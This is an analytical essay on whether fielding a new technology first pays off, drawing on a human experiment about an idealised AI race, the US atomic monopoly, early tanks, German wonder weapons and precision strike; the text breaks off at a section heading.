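Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, while a typical nine-round game paid about 5 to 22 units along the way. The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for one who chose it half the time.

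The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. People in the 90% group did not play more safely than those in the 60% group, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, seems to have played Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, and it is fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

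There is better evidence that players copied each other. Among players who were about level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Even this is a correlation, from a short game where the risk fell only on the player taking it. It gives some reason to expect a rival to respond to hasty fielding by fielding hastily too, but little reason to think the side behind is especially reckless.

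### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just over four years, from Hiroshima in 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, had thought the Soviets might need as many as 20 years. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

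Soviet spies had obtained the design of the plutonium bomb before the war ended, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy, so part of the Soviet response would have come whatever the Americans did. But Stalin gave the project top priority within two weeks of Hiroshima, so the bombing probably sped up the response.

The useful lead is harder to date than the monopoly. The United States had nine bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 at the end of 1948, and assembling the early ones took a large specialist crew. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. If effective scale means enough bombs to win a war, the Americans may not have reached it before the monopoly ended.

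The monopoly did not give the Americans much visible leverage either. Their diplomats got few concessions from it in the talks of late 1945. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and the blockade failed mainly because of the airlift. Nobody can rule out that Stalin would have gone further if the United States had had no bomb, because successful deterrence leaves little evidence.

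The American advantage outlasted the first Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs in 1950 and could not do comparable damage to the United States for several more years. If the useful lead is measured by effective use at scale, most of it probably came after the American monopoly ended.

*A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, describes how American officials argued about this lead from 1949 to 1954. An advantage that is sure to shrink tempts its owner to use it while it lasts, and Trachtenberg found that people in and around the government discussed preventive war, meaning an attack before the Soviet Union grew stronger, more seriously than historians had supposed. He also argues that the changing balance made officials cautious about widening the Korean War in the winter of 1950–51, when they felt weak, and more willing to escalate once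 rearmament had made them stronger. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered privately whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, but he formally rejected preventive war the following year. The United States had a large edge in those years, but its leaders were not prepared to use it for most purposes short of a world war.

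## British tanks in 1916 and German armoured divisions in 1940

Unlike the first atomic bombs, which worked but were scarce, the first tanks often did not work. When Britain sent tanks into battle in September 1916, most of them could not get through a day's fighting. France first used its own tanks seven months later, and Germany 18 months later. Britain kept using tanks and learned a good deal, yet in May 1940 the German army used them far better than the British or the French did. This suggests that early experience does not reliably give a lasting advantage.

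### The first attack

The Mark I tank was a 28-ton steel box on tracks, built to cross trenches, flatten barbed wire and destroy machine-gun posts. General Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, decided to use it in the Battle of the Somme. The army set aside 49 tanks for the attack of 15 September 1916, according to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*. Only 32 reached the start line; the others broke down or got stuck on the way. Of those 32, 18 went into action and 14 had mechanical failures or became trapped in shell holes and trenches. The website Weapons and Warfare instead counts 35 tanks at the start line and 31 crossing the German trenches, perhaps because a tank that crossed one trench and then stopped can be counted as either having gone into action or having failed.

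The tanks also did some harm to their own side. *15 September 1916*, a tank-by-tank record of the battle, describes one that fired by mistake on a London battalion crowded into a trench, killing several men, and then got stuck for 14 hours. It also describes how the gunners left a gap in their barrage so that three tanks could advance on a strongpoint called the Quadrilateral. Only one of the three got into action, so the infantry there walked towards machine guns that the artillery had not shelled.

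Most crews had never been in battle. One gunner quoted by The Tank Museum remembered inadequate instructions and little or no cooperation with the infantry. The attack took the villages of Flers and Courcelette and gained about 2,500 yards on a three-mile front. That was much better than the first day of the Somme, but it did not break the German line.

### The quarrel over waiting

Ernest Swinton, one of the army officers who had proposed the tank, argued in February 1916 that the army should save its tanks for one large attack with infantry and artillery. He thought surprise would work only once, so he opposed using tanks a few at a time as they left the factory. Winston Churchill, who had backed the tank's early development as minister for the navy, agreed, and complained after the Somme that the army had used them too soon and on too small a scale. Some of Haig's staff also wanted to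 wait for a mass attack.

According to *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916*, Haig had wanted many more tanks in time for the opening of the offensive on 1 July. By September his army had suffered enormous losses and he believed that the Germans might be close to breaking, so he used the tanks he had. Afterwards he remarked, "Wherever the tanks advanced, we took our objectives", and within days he asked for a thousand more. His remark is weak evidence that the tanks were effective, since those that kept going may have been on easier ground.

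History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* says that Haig's decision will always be controversial. The critics were partly right about what the enemy would do. German infantry already had armour-piercing bullets, made to penetrate steel shields, that could also penetrate the Mark I's armour. German troops also widened trenches and moved some field guns forward. When France first used tanks, in April 1917, it lost more than half of about 130, mainly to artillery.

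However, the Germans were slow to copy the tank, and built only about 20 of their own model before the war ended. Their high command seems to have thought, correctly, that the machines on the Somme were clumsy and unreliable. Waiting would also have taken longer than the critics implied. The British could find only about 60 tanks for the Battle of Arras in April 1917, and they did not have several hundred ready for one attack until that November. An army that had waited until then would have surprised the enemy, but its crews and commanders would have had no experience of using tanks in battle.

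### Cambrai and Amiens

The army and its engineers made good use of those 14 months. They dropped the wheeled tail meant to help the Mark I steer. The Mark IV, which fought from June 1917, stored its petrol outside the crew compartment and had armour that could keep out armour-piercing bullets. One man could steer the Mark V of 1918, while earlier models needed four. Engineers could have found the steering faults on a training ground in England, but they were less likely to learn there how infantry would behave behind a tank under fire or how badly weeks of shelling would break up the ground.

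At Cambrai on 20 November 1917 the British used 378 fighting tanks on firm ground. The infantry had practised following them, and the tanks carried large bundles of brushwood to drop into the widened trenches. The artillery opened fire without the days of ranging shots that normally warned the defenders. The troops advanced about four miles in places on the first day, but 179 tanks were out of action by the end of it. Of these, 71 had broken down, 43 had got stuck, and enemy fire had stopped only 65.

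Near the village of Flesquières, German field guns destroyed a large share of the tanks lost to enemy fire. The general commanding the German division there, whose brother had fought French tanks, had trained his gunners to hit moving targets. Ten days later the Germans counterattacked without tanks, using small groups of infantry that slipped past strongpoints, and took back most of the ground.

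At Amiens in August 1918 the British used tanks effectively in large numbers, but the numbers fell quickly. About 414 fought on the first day, 145 on the second, 85 on the third, 38 on the fourth and 6 on the fifth. Some of this decline was due to unreliability, but enemy guns also hit many of the tanks, and heat and fumes exhausted the crews. By then the Germans also had mines and a large anti-tank rifle. The first day was still one of the worst of the war for the German army, and the British kept advancing through the autumn by relying mostly on infantry and guns.

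By 1918, early use had taught the British to treat the tank as one part of a team. Heavy guns silenced the enemy's artillery while infantry and tanks advanced together behind a moving curtain of shells, and aircraft reported targets. But they did not have the best tank. UK Land Power's *The light army / heavy army cycle* (2021) notes that Britain was the first to deploy tanks but France deployed the most. Many of the French tanks were Renault FTs, which carried their gun in a rotating turret, as nearly all later tanks have done.

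### How Britain unlearned the lesson

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, thinks Britain's trouble over the next 20 years was nearly the opposite of the usual story, in which conservative generals ignored the tank. In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), he argues that military innovation can make a force worse, and is most likely to do so when the state's commitments exceed its resources. The force then gives up methods that work to free resources for a new one that it has not shown to work. Kuo's definition of innovation does not require it to make a force more effective.

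*The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo 2021), a conference draft on the same thesis, describes the mechanism. When a service's commitments grow while its money and troops shrink, its officers fear that it cannot do its job at all. They become receptive to radical proposals, interpret thin evidence generously, and hurry past objections. In war the new method disappoints, and the service can no longer fall back on the old one.

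After the First World War, the British army had to defend an empire that had grown from about a fifth of the world's land to a quarter. It also had duties in Ireland and, under the Locarno Treaty, in Europe. In August 1919 the cabinet told the services to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. Ministers later made the ten years restart each day, and did not drop the assumption until 1932. The army's budget fell by a quarter between 1922–23 and 1925–26.

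The writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart argued that the army could win with few losses by sending fast tanks, fighting almost alone, behind an enemy to wreck his headquarters. They said the same tanks would also police the empire. Liddell Hart was a former infantry captain, while Fuller had been the Tank Corps' chief staff officer and had helped to plan Cambrai. Fuller had more experience of tank warfare than almost anyone alive, but he still expected too much of tanks.

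The British army tested the idea in 1927 by forming the Experimental Mechanized Force, the first fully mechanized combat brigade in the world. In that year's main exercise, an infantry division marched overnight and reached the high ground before the force did. In 1928 the same division, with some tanks and armoured cars added, held the force to a stalemate. Liddell Hart concluded that the force needed to get rid of its unarmoured vehicles. In 1934 a larger force built around a tank brigade lost when its opponents blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and the tank officers blamed the commander.

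They had some grounds for doubting the results. The army was so short of money that the units often lacked suitable vehicles, and one experimental medium tank could cost more than a year's budget for tank experiments. The general who ran the 1928 exercises admitted that he had designed them to expose the force's limitations. Flags stood in for anti-tank guns, and Liddell Hart objected that flags were much cheaper than guns. But British tanks had met real anti-tank fire from 1916 to 1918, and tanks of the 1930s still could not survive a direct hit from a small high-velocity gun. By 1939 the British armoured division contained only one infantry battalion, whereas four later became standard.

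### What Germany did without tanks

The Versailles Treaty banned Germany from having tanks and limited its army to 100,000 men. From the end of 1919 Hans von Seeckt, who ran the army's disguised general staff and became head of the army in 1920, had about 400 officers study the lessons of the war. They also read foreign journals and followed the British exercises. It is hard to know how much they owed to British writers, because one of them, Liddell Hart, later persuaded the German tank general Heinz Guderian to add a passage praising him to the English edition of Guderian's memoirs.

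German soldiers trained with dummy tanks made from cars and canvas. From 1929 to 1933 the army also ran a secret tank school with the Soviet Union at Kazan. According to Kuo, the army considered two radical plans in this period and dropped both. Seeckt wanted a small mobile force that would strike before an enemy mobilized. Other officers wanted to fight a guerrilla war, but that plan failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. By 1932 the army had settled on using tanks as part of a mechanized force that combined all arms.

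Germany formed its first three panzer (armoured) divisions in October 1935. Each had its own infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns that could move with the tanks. Guderian, who had been a signals officer, insisted on radios so that commanders could change the plan while their tanks were moving. Many tanks broke down on the march into Austria in 1938, and the army improved its repair and fuel arrangements. *The German Armored Army*, a wartime study by the US War Department, notes that the organization was complete when the war began and that the Polish campaign tested it further. After Poland the army found that its four "light" divisions had too few tanks and rebuilt them as panzer divisions, which made ten in all.

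German officers therefore also learned by using tanks, but much later than the British and with a better machine. They could also study the British and French experience of 1916–18, including what it was like to be attacked by tanks.

### May 1940

The Allies had more tanks when Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. Chris Intel Corner's *WWII Myths* (2013), a blog post, uses figures from the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser to put the Allied total at 4,204: 3,254 French tanks on the north-eastern front, 640 British tanks (more than half of them still on their way), and about 270 Belgian and 40 Dutch armoured vehicles. It cites another book for the panzer divisions' 2,582 tanks. These included 554 Panzer Is, armed only with machine guns, and 920 Panzer IIs, with a 20 mm gun, so more than half the German tanks had little chance against a good Allied one.

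| Tank | Thickest armour | Main gun | Men in turret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panzer II (German) | About 15 mm, more on some | 20 mm | 1 |
| Panzer III (German) | 30 mm | 37 mm | 3 |
| Panzer IV (German) | 30 mm | Short 75 mm | 3 |
| Renault R35 (French) | About 40 mm | Short 37 mm | 1 |
| Somua S35 (French) | 47 mm | 47 mm | 1 |
| Char B1 bis (French) | 60 mm | 47 mm, plus a 75 mm in the hull | 1 |
| Matilda II (British) | 78 mm | 40 mm | 3 |

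The last column helps explain why the better-armed side lost. A French commander alone in his turret had to look for targets, direct the driver, and load and fire the gun. Many French tanks also had no radio. In a Panzer III the commander could concentrate on commanding and talk to the other tanks by radio.

France had spread much of its armour among the infantry, but it also had armoured divisions. Near Hannut in Belgium, two of its mechanized divisions fought two panzer divisions on fairly even terms for two days. Further south, German tanks caught the French 1st Armoured Division while many of its heavy tanks were waiting for fuel. The Germans had given more thought to supply. Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, notes that they gave the main panzer group extra lorries with a combined capacity of 4,800 tons.

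German infantry and engineers, not tanks, made the decisive breach. On 13 May, they crossed the river Meuse near Sedan in small boats while aircraft bombed the French positions for hours. Tanks followed once the engineers had built a bridge. The tanks then drove for the Channel without waiting for the slower artillery, and cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. When British tanks counterattacked at Arras on 21 May, ordinary German anti-tank shells bounced off the Matildas, so the Germans turned field guns and heavy anti-aircraft guns on them.

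### Testing Kuo's argument in the desert

Kuo's test uses the war in North Africa from February 1941 to November 1942. British forces there usually had more infantry, tanks and artillery than their opponents, and the open desert was the sort of ground the tank enthusiasts had hoped for. He leaves out the French campaign because British armour played only a small and late part in it.

The British mostly did badly for 16 months. Their armoured brigades went looking for tank battles without close support from infantry or guns. German tanks drew them towards hidden anti-tank guns, which British artillery could have suppressed if it had been working with the tanks. Kuo finds that results improved after the British brought back the methods of 1918. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein, Lieutenant General Bernard Montgomery spent nearly two months retraining his army for a rehearsed attack led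 by infantry and artillery. He expected 13,000 casualties over 10 to 12 days, and his army suffered 13,110 over 12 days.

Other things changed in 1942. The British had new American tanks and better anti-tank guns, and at El Alamein they had about twice as many tanks as their opponents, who were short of fuel at the end of a long supply line. Retraining probably mattered a lot, because earlier British attacks had failed despite superior numbers, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other changes.

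Kuo's comparison with Germany is also not straightforward. He classes Germany's mismatch as milder, although an army of 100,000 men that hoped to overturn the European settlement might seem to have had the worst one of all. His reason is that the government shared the army's aims and the army expected to rearm, so its officers did not feel that their profession was in crisis. That is plausible, but it makes the theory depend on how officers felt about the gap as well as on its size. Kuo treats Germany as an illustration and does not claim that a smaller gap makes innovation succeed. He has a good answer to the suggestion that Britain simply lacked money for tanks. Britain had plenty of usable medium tanks in the 1920s, when Germany had none, and by August 1939 it was building more tanks a month than Germany.

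### Twenty-four years and other objections

The most obvious objection is the 24-year gap. Britain fielded the Mark I, which moved at walking pace, for use in the First World War, not to gain an advantage in 1940. In that first war, the early start did no obvious lasting harm and probably helped, since by 1918 the British and French had thousands of tanks and the Germans had only a few dozen, including captured ones. The later history is better evidence about how experience fades than about the effects of fielding a technology first. British officers wrote the right lesson into their doctrine after 1918 but lost it within about ten years because their tanks faced no enemy fire and money was short.

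German tank methods also do not fully explain the victory of 1940. Frieser (2013) argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, an official German history first published in 1995, that the victory was not inevitable. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, had sent his best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands, so it was in the wrong place when the Germans crossed the Meuse at Sedan. Jennings attributes the victory partly to German deception, missed French opportunities and luck. Guderian kept advancing after his superiors told him to halt. If he had been more cautious, or the French reserve better placed, the offensive might have failed and historians might now consider the panzer division a mistake. Geography also mattered. The panzers could reach the Channel from the Meuse in about a week, but they could not cross it, and in 1941 they ran out of strength before they could finish a campaign in the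 much larger Soviet Union.

The German edge did not last long either. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes catching up with a rival's new weapons and methods as a central part of military affairs for millennia. The United States set up its Armored Force in July 1940, within weeks of the fall of France. The Soviet army lost most of its tanks in 1941 and rebuilt its armoured corps while fighting. In November 1942, two and a half years after Sedan, it used them to encircle a German army at Stalingrad. By then the Soviet Union was building about four times as many tanks as Germany.

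## German jets, rockets and submarines fielded before they were ready

By 1943 Germany's enemies were building far more tanks, aircraft and ships than it could, and its leaders hoped that better weapons would make up the difference. Between the spring and autumn of 1944, German forces brought into service the world's first jet fighter, rocket fighter, cruise missile and ballistic missile. German industry was also mass-producing a new kind of submarine without having built a prototype.

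Germany rushed these weapons into service partly to avenge the bombing of its cities and partly for propaganda, because Joseph Goebbels had been promising "wonder weapons" since 1943. There was also a reasonable argument for haste, since Germany was likely to lose the war in 1945 and a lead that began in 1946 would have been useless.

Michael Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's air and space museum, argues in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (Neufeld 2020) that these weapons came too early, when the technology was still too new to have a decisive effect. The rocket fighter, for example, used up its fuel in five minutes and had to glide home, and American pilots learned to shoot it down on the way. Neufeld disagrees with the common view that the weapons came too late to save Germany, and argues that Germany was bound to lose anyway from 1941, once Hitler had invaded the Soviet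 Union and taken on the United States as well.

### The Me 262 and its engine

The Messerschmitt 262 was a much more practical aircraft. It had two jet engines and four 30 mm cannon, and it could outrun every Allied fighter. It first flew on jet power alone in July 1942. Its weak point was the engine, the Junkers Jumo 004.

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through a turbine, whose blades must spin fast at temperatures that soften ordinary steel. According to Weapons and Warfare, the first Jumo engines contained more nickel, cobalt and molybdenum than Germany could spare for mass production. The designer, Anselm Franz, switched the hot parts to mild steel coated in aluminium and used hollow blades of chromium-manganese steel, cooled by air blown through them.

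This was ingenious, but the parts did not last. According to Price's *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the blades slowly stretched and the combustion tubes buckled. Pre-production engines rarely ran for more than ten hours. In June 1944 the nominal life reached 25 hours, and the Germans decided this was enough to start mass production.

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* puts production at more than 5,000 engines. If each lasted 25 hours, 5,000 engines would have provided about 50 flying hours for each of the roughly 1,200 twin-engine Me 262s that the German air force accepted. The true figure was probably lower, since some engines failed early and others went into a jet bomber. Some counts put production at about 8,000 engines, which would raise the figure to about 80 hours.

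The air force therefore had many more jets than it could use. By 10 January 1945 it had received more than 500, but only about 60 were with operational units, and none of those were day fighters. The number with front-line units peaked at about 180 in April. The jet fighters flew 58 sorties on their busiest day.

Allied pilots soon found that the Me 262 was nearly helpless at low speed. Its engines responded slowly to the throttle, so a pilot slowing to land usually could not speed up in time to escape. Allied fighters therefore waited over the jets' airfields. On 7 October 1944 an American pilot, Urban Drew, dived on two Me 262s as they took off and shot down both. The jet's tyres, made of synthetic and reclaimed rubber, also tended to burst in heavy landings because it touched down at about 115 miles an hour.

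Price's figures show how much the results varied.

| Date | Me 262 activity | Allied aircraft shot down | Me 262s lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full month, autumn 1944 | One small fighter unit | 19 claimed | 6 in combat, 7 in accidents or after failures |
| 9 February 1945 | Several fighters | None (1 damaged) | 6 |
| 18 March 1945 | 28 fighters in action | 8 | 2 |
| 31 March 1945 | 58 sorties | 16 | 4 |
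| 10 April 1945 | 55 fighters | About 17 | 27 |

On 18 and 31 March the Me 262s shot down four aircraft for each one they lost. But even on 31 March, their best day, they destroyed less than 1% of the Allied aircraft over Germany. On 10 April they lost almost half the jets they sent up, many while returning to land short of fuel.

Pilot training and experience were also a problem. The unit that did so badly on 9 February consisted of former bomber pilots, whom the air force had chosen because they could fly on instruments in bad weather. They had little training in air combat. Walther Hagenah, an experienced fighter pilot who converted to the jet in early 1945, remembered ground school lasting one afternoon. The instructors warned him that rough handling could set the engines on fire, but would not let him look at one because it was secret. Some pilots in his unit had only about 100 hours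 of total flying experience. The unit also ran short of spare engines and occasionally of jet fuel, which he blamed on the collapse of transport. Fuel shortages did help the jet force in one way, by grounding so many piston-engined fighters that some of Germany's best pilots became free to fly jets.

### Did Hitler's bomber order cause the delay?

At a meeting on 23 May 1944, Hitler learned that none of the Me 262 jets built so far could carry bombs. He was furious, and ordered that the first ones go to bomber units. He wanted about 50 of them to attack Allied troops as they landed in France. In a well-known version of the story, Hitler wasted the jet by insisting that it serve as a bomber, but Price considers the planned attacks sensible, since few other German aircraft could have got through the Allied fighters.

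The engine shortage is strong evidence against blaming Hitler's order for the delay in fielding jet fighters. In May 1944 the Jumo 004 was not ready for mass production, so the air force could not have had many working jets that summer, whether fighters or bombers. When Hitler withdrew the order in September, more than 100 fighter airframes had no engines. Price estimates that the order delayed the first jet fighter unit by less than three weeks. Hush-Kit's *10 myths you shouldn't believe about the Messerschmitt 262* (2022) dates the withdrawal to November, but even if that is right, the fighter unit was already in action by early October.

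The order did affect how the air force used its few working jets. In January 1945, 52 of the 60 or so operational aircraft were fighter-bombers, and they achieved very little. For much of 1944, their pilots were told to stay above 13,000 feet over enemy territory so that the Allies would not capture an engine. They could not hit much from that height, so the rule did more to protect the secret than to hurt the enemy. The fear was understandable, as Germany had lost the secret of its magnetic mine early in the war when the British recovered one intact.

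### The Gloster Meteor

Britain's first jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, entered service in July 1944, the same month as the first operational Me 262 unit. The Meteor's Rolls-Royce Welland engines compressed air with a single wheel that flung it outwards. The Me 262's Jumo engines used a row of bladed discs, which had more room for improvement but were harder to get right. Britain could also obtain nickel alloys that Germany lacked. The Welland ran for about 180 hours between overhauls, about seven times the Jumo's nominal life.

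The early Meteor reached about 415 miles an hour, compared with 540 for the Me 262, and was no faster than the best piston-engined fighters. The Royal Air Force first used it over England against V-1 flying bombs and shot down about 14. It kept the Meteor away from German-held territory until 1945, partly because it feared the Germans would capture an engine, and no Meteor fought an Me 262.

The Meteor achieved less in the war than the Me 262 did. Britain could accept this because its piston-engined fighters were already winning. Giffard, in *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, finds that Britain produced relatively few jet engines but put its effort into design, and ended the war with a range of designs that no other country could match. In November 1945 a Meteor with newer engines set a world speed record of 606 miles an hour, and manufacturers eventually built nearly 4,000 Meteors. The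 comparison suggests that holding back production while engineers improve a design can work well, provided the force doesn't urgently need the weapon.

### The V-2

The V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive some 200 miles. It arrived faster than sound, so nobody could shoot it down. German army crews first fired it successfully on 8 September 1944, at Paris and London, and had launched about 3,000 by the end of the war. But as Neufeld explains, it was so inaccurate that its crews could aim only at a large urban area. Many rockets failed in flight or exploded in the countryside.

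The V-2 killed a little over 5,000 people on the Allied side, fewer than two per rocket launched, and more people died making it. In *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (2020), Neufeld attributes the deaths of at least 10,000 prisoners to V-2 work at an underground factory near Nordhausen, and thinks up to 10,000 more may have died at the programme's other sites. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons* reports that the V-1 and V-2 together killed more than 15,000 people and that an estimated 20,000 died producing them.

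The whole German war economy, including production of some Jumo engines, depended on forced labour, so the Nazis would have used it for mature weapons too. But haste made conditions at Nordhausen worse. The SS considered rocket production so urgent that it built no barracks at first, and prisoners slept in the tunnels while blasting went on day and night. By the end of the first winter, 3,000 prisoners had died there.

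The V-1, a small pilotless aircraft, was also very inaccurate, but a V-2 cost at least ten times as much. Germany launched about 22,000 V-1s, and for a few weeks in the summer of 1944 they caused real alarm in London. By August British gunners were shooting down many more of them, and Allied troops soon overran the launch sites in France. The V-1 still forced the Allies to spend a lot on defence. They spent less on trying to stop the V-2 because there was almost no defence against it.

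Weapons and Warfare cites an estimate by the official US Strategic Bombing Survey that the V-weapons of 1944–45 cost Germany as much as 24,000 fighters would have, roughly a year of fighter production at its wartime peak. The figure probably overstates the military loss, because by late 1944 Germany lacked the fuel and trained pilots for the fighters it already had. The money would have bought more if Germany had spent it earlier, or on something that didn't need fuel.

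### The Type XXI submarine

Haste was easier to justify for the Type XXI submarine. In *Innovation for Its Own Sake* (2014), the historian Marcus Jones argues that the decision to build it was more rational than its reputation as a wishful "wonder weapon" suggests. Germany lost 43 submarines in May 1943. Allied aircraft and escorts with radar forced the older boats under water, where they were too slow to catch a convoy. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the navy, could give up the Atlantic or try to build a much better boat.

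According to Jones, German engineers had already designed a large hull for a submarine that ran on hydrogen peroxide and needed enormous amounts of fuel. In November 1942 they thought of filling the fuel space with batteries instead, which gave the boat about three times the battery capacity of the larger existing type. The design called for 18 knots under water for an hour and a half, and the boat could recharge its batteries through a snorkel, a tube that let its diesel engines draw in air while it was just below the surface.

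Albert Speer, the armaments minister, promised the first boat for April 1944 and decided there was no time for a prototype. Weapons and Warfare describes how Otto Merker, whom Speer had brought in from the car industry, had the boats built in sections. Naval engineers estimated this would cut building time from about 22 months to between five and nine.

The inland firms that made the sections had little experience of naval work. The economic historian Adam Tooze, quoted in the forum thread *The type XXl........A war winner?*, writes that sections reached the shipyards with errors of up to 3 cm. The boats leaked, their rudders jammed, and unevenly welded hulls could crack under pressure. A boat that took 175 days to build needed another 120 days of repairs. The total of just under ten months was still less than half the time that the engineers expected the old method to take, so skipping the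 prototype may have saved time.

The navy could make little use of the time saved. *Getting ready*, an online history of the boats, says that Germany planned to have 381 by 1 May 1945 but commissioned only 119. It attributes 202 of the missing boats to organizational faults in the building programme and 60 to the bombing of shipyards. At the end of the war, only one of the 119 was fully ready for combat. Twelve were almost ready, 86 were fitting out, training or on trials, and Allied attacks or accidents had destroyed 20. Crews needed six or seven months of training, about twice as long as for the older boats, and British aircraft kept mining the bay where they trained.

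The one ready boat, U-2511, began its only war patrol on 30 April 1945. A second, U-3008, left port on 3 May but may only have been heading to Norway for supplies. After hearing of the surrender, U-2511's captain made a practice attack on a British cruiser and got within 500 metres unnoticed. If the story is accurate, the boat could do what its designers intended, at least with a hand-picked crew.

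Germany built a much smaller coastal submarine, the Type XXIII, at the same time and also in sections. The navy commissioned 61 of the 95 it had planned, and six were fully ready at the end of the war. Type XXIIIs sank a few merchant ships, and none were lost on patrol. Both programmes faced the same bombing and shortages, which suggests that the Type XXI's size and complexity caused much of its trouble.

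American engineers who studied captured boats reached a similar view of the design. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard's *Former German Submarines* (1946) says that the Germans started building the Type XXI before they had fully thought it through. For example, they had removed the superchargers from the diesel engines, which reduced power. The boats also seem never to have reached 18 knots. The engineers still advised the US Navy to exploit the type as fully as possible.

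### What another year of testing would have fixed

Testing would probably have helped the Type XXI most. A prototype could have revealed the problems with the engines and hydraulics before dozens of boats had them, and trial sections could have shown that the inland firms needed better tools. But more time would not have cleared the mines from the training area. Jones also points out that the new boats still needed long-range patrol aircraft to find convoys. He doubts that large numbers of Type XXIs would have changed the Atlantic war as much as Dönitz hoped.

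Another year might have given the Me 262 better throttle controls, stronger landing gear and properly trained pilots. But the engine's life was short partly because the Allied blockade limited Germany's supply of nickel, and more testing would not have fixed that shortage. A larger first force could have done more damage, as Adolf Galland, the general in charge of fighters, concluded after the first unit's heavy losses. It would still have had to take off and land under Allied patrols.

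More testing would have helped the V-2 least. Engineers could have kept more of the rockets from breaking up in flight, but a more reliable V-2 would still have carried only a ton of conventional explosive, with too little accuracy to hit a target smaller than a large city. Ballistic missiles became decisive weapons only with better guidance and nuclear warheads, which Germany was far from having.

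In all three cases, waiting another year would also have taken Germany past its surrender in May 1945. The German experience is therefore weak evidence about whether a state at peace should wait or hurry. It shows that factories can turn out an immature weapon much faster than a force can learn to use it. Price thinks the Germans, if anything, started producing the Me 262 too soon, since airframes were leaving the assembly lines before the engine was ready.

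### What the victors took

Germany's enemies gained the most from these weapons. Wernher von Braun, the head of the rocket programme, surrendered to the Americans with more than 100 of his staff. According to Wikipedia (2015), the Americans also shipped home enough parts for about 80 V-2s. They used these rockets for research and training, and von Braun's team later developed the Redstone, a nuclear-armed missile that entered service in 1958. The Soviet Union also used German engineers to rebuild the V-2, which saved it a lot of time in 1945 and 1946. It relied very little on them after 1947, and its own engineers tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957.

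The Type XXI also influenced submarines after the war. The US Navy tested two captured boats and rebuilt many of its wartime submarines with bigger batteries and smoother hulls. The Soviet navy used ideas from the Type XXI in the submarines it built in large numbers in the 1950s.

The most valuable German work on jets was mostly research that had never reached the front. German scientists had found in wind tunnels that sweeping a wing backwards delays the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. The Me 262's wings were slightly swept, but mainly to correct the aircraft's balance after its engines turned out heavier than planned. American engineers found the wind-tunnel data in 1945, and Boeing and North American Aviation used them to redesign a bomber and a fighter that had begun with straight wings. An American scientist, Robert Jones, had worked out the same principle independently,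 so the German data probably only sped up the change.

The German case is an extreme example of followers learning from a leader, because rivals can't normally seize a first mover's laboratories and hire its engineers. The Soviet Union first copied the German Jumo engine, then bought a much better one from Rolls-Royce in 1946–47, copied that too, and put it in the MiG-15, a swept-wing fighter. In 1951 Australian pilots flew Meteors against MiG-15s over Korea and were so badly outclassed that their squadron soon switched mainly to ground attack.

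## Soviet theory and American practice in precision strike

In 1944, V-2 missiles could reach London but weren't accurate enough to hit a chosen building. By the 1970s, electronics had made bombs that accurate, and the harder problem was finding a target and hitting it before it moved. American engineers built most of the equipment for this. Soviet officers understood how it would change war years before the Pentagon did, but their country couldn't build it. The Americans then kept their lead for about two decades, far longer than Germany kept its lead in tank warfare.

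### The reconnaissance-strike complex

Soviet theorists called the complete system a reconnaissance-strike complex. Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, lists its parts as wide-area sensors, guided weapons, and automated command and control that links the two in near real time.

Suppose a column of tanks is 80 km behind the front and driving towards it. A radar aircraft detects the moving vehicles and sends their position to a command post. Computers there combine the position with other reports, officers choose the target, and a missile battery fires within minutes. The missile releases small guided weapons over the column, and these home in on individual tanks. A delay at any step can give the tanks time to move out of the target area.

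Watts, a former US Air Force officer, thinks the link between sensor and weapon matters more than the weapon's range. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, an F-117 stealth aircraft hit a telephone exchange in Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb. Intelligence staff had chosen the building beforehand, so the targeting worked much as it had for American bombers over Germany. A drone over Pakistan that finds a Taliban leader and attacks him on the orders of a crew in Nevada is much closer to the Soviet idea, even though its missile flies only a few miles.

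### What Ogarkov's officers saw

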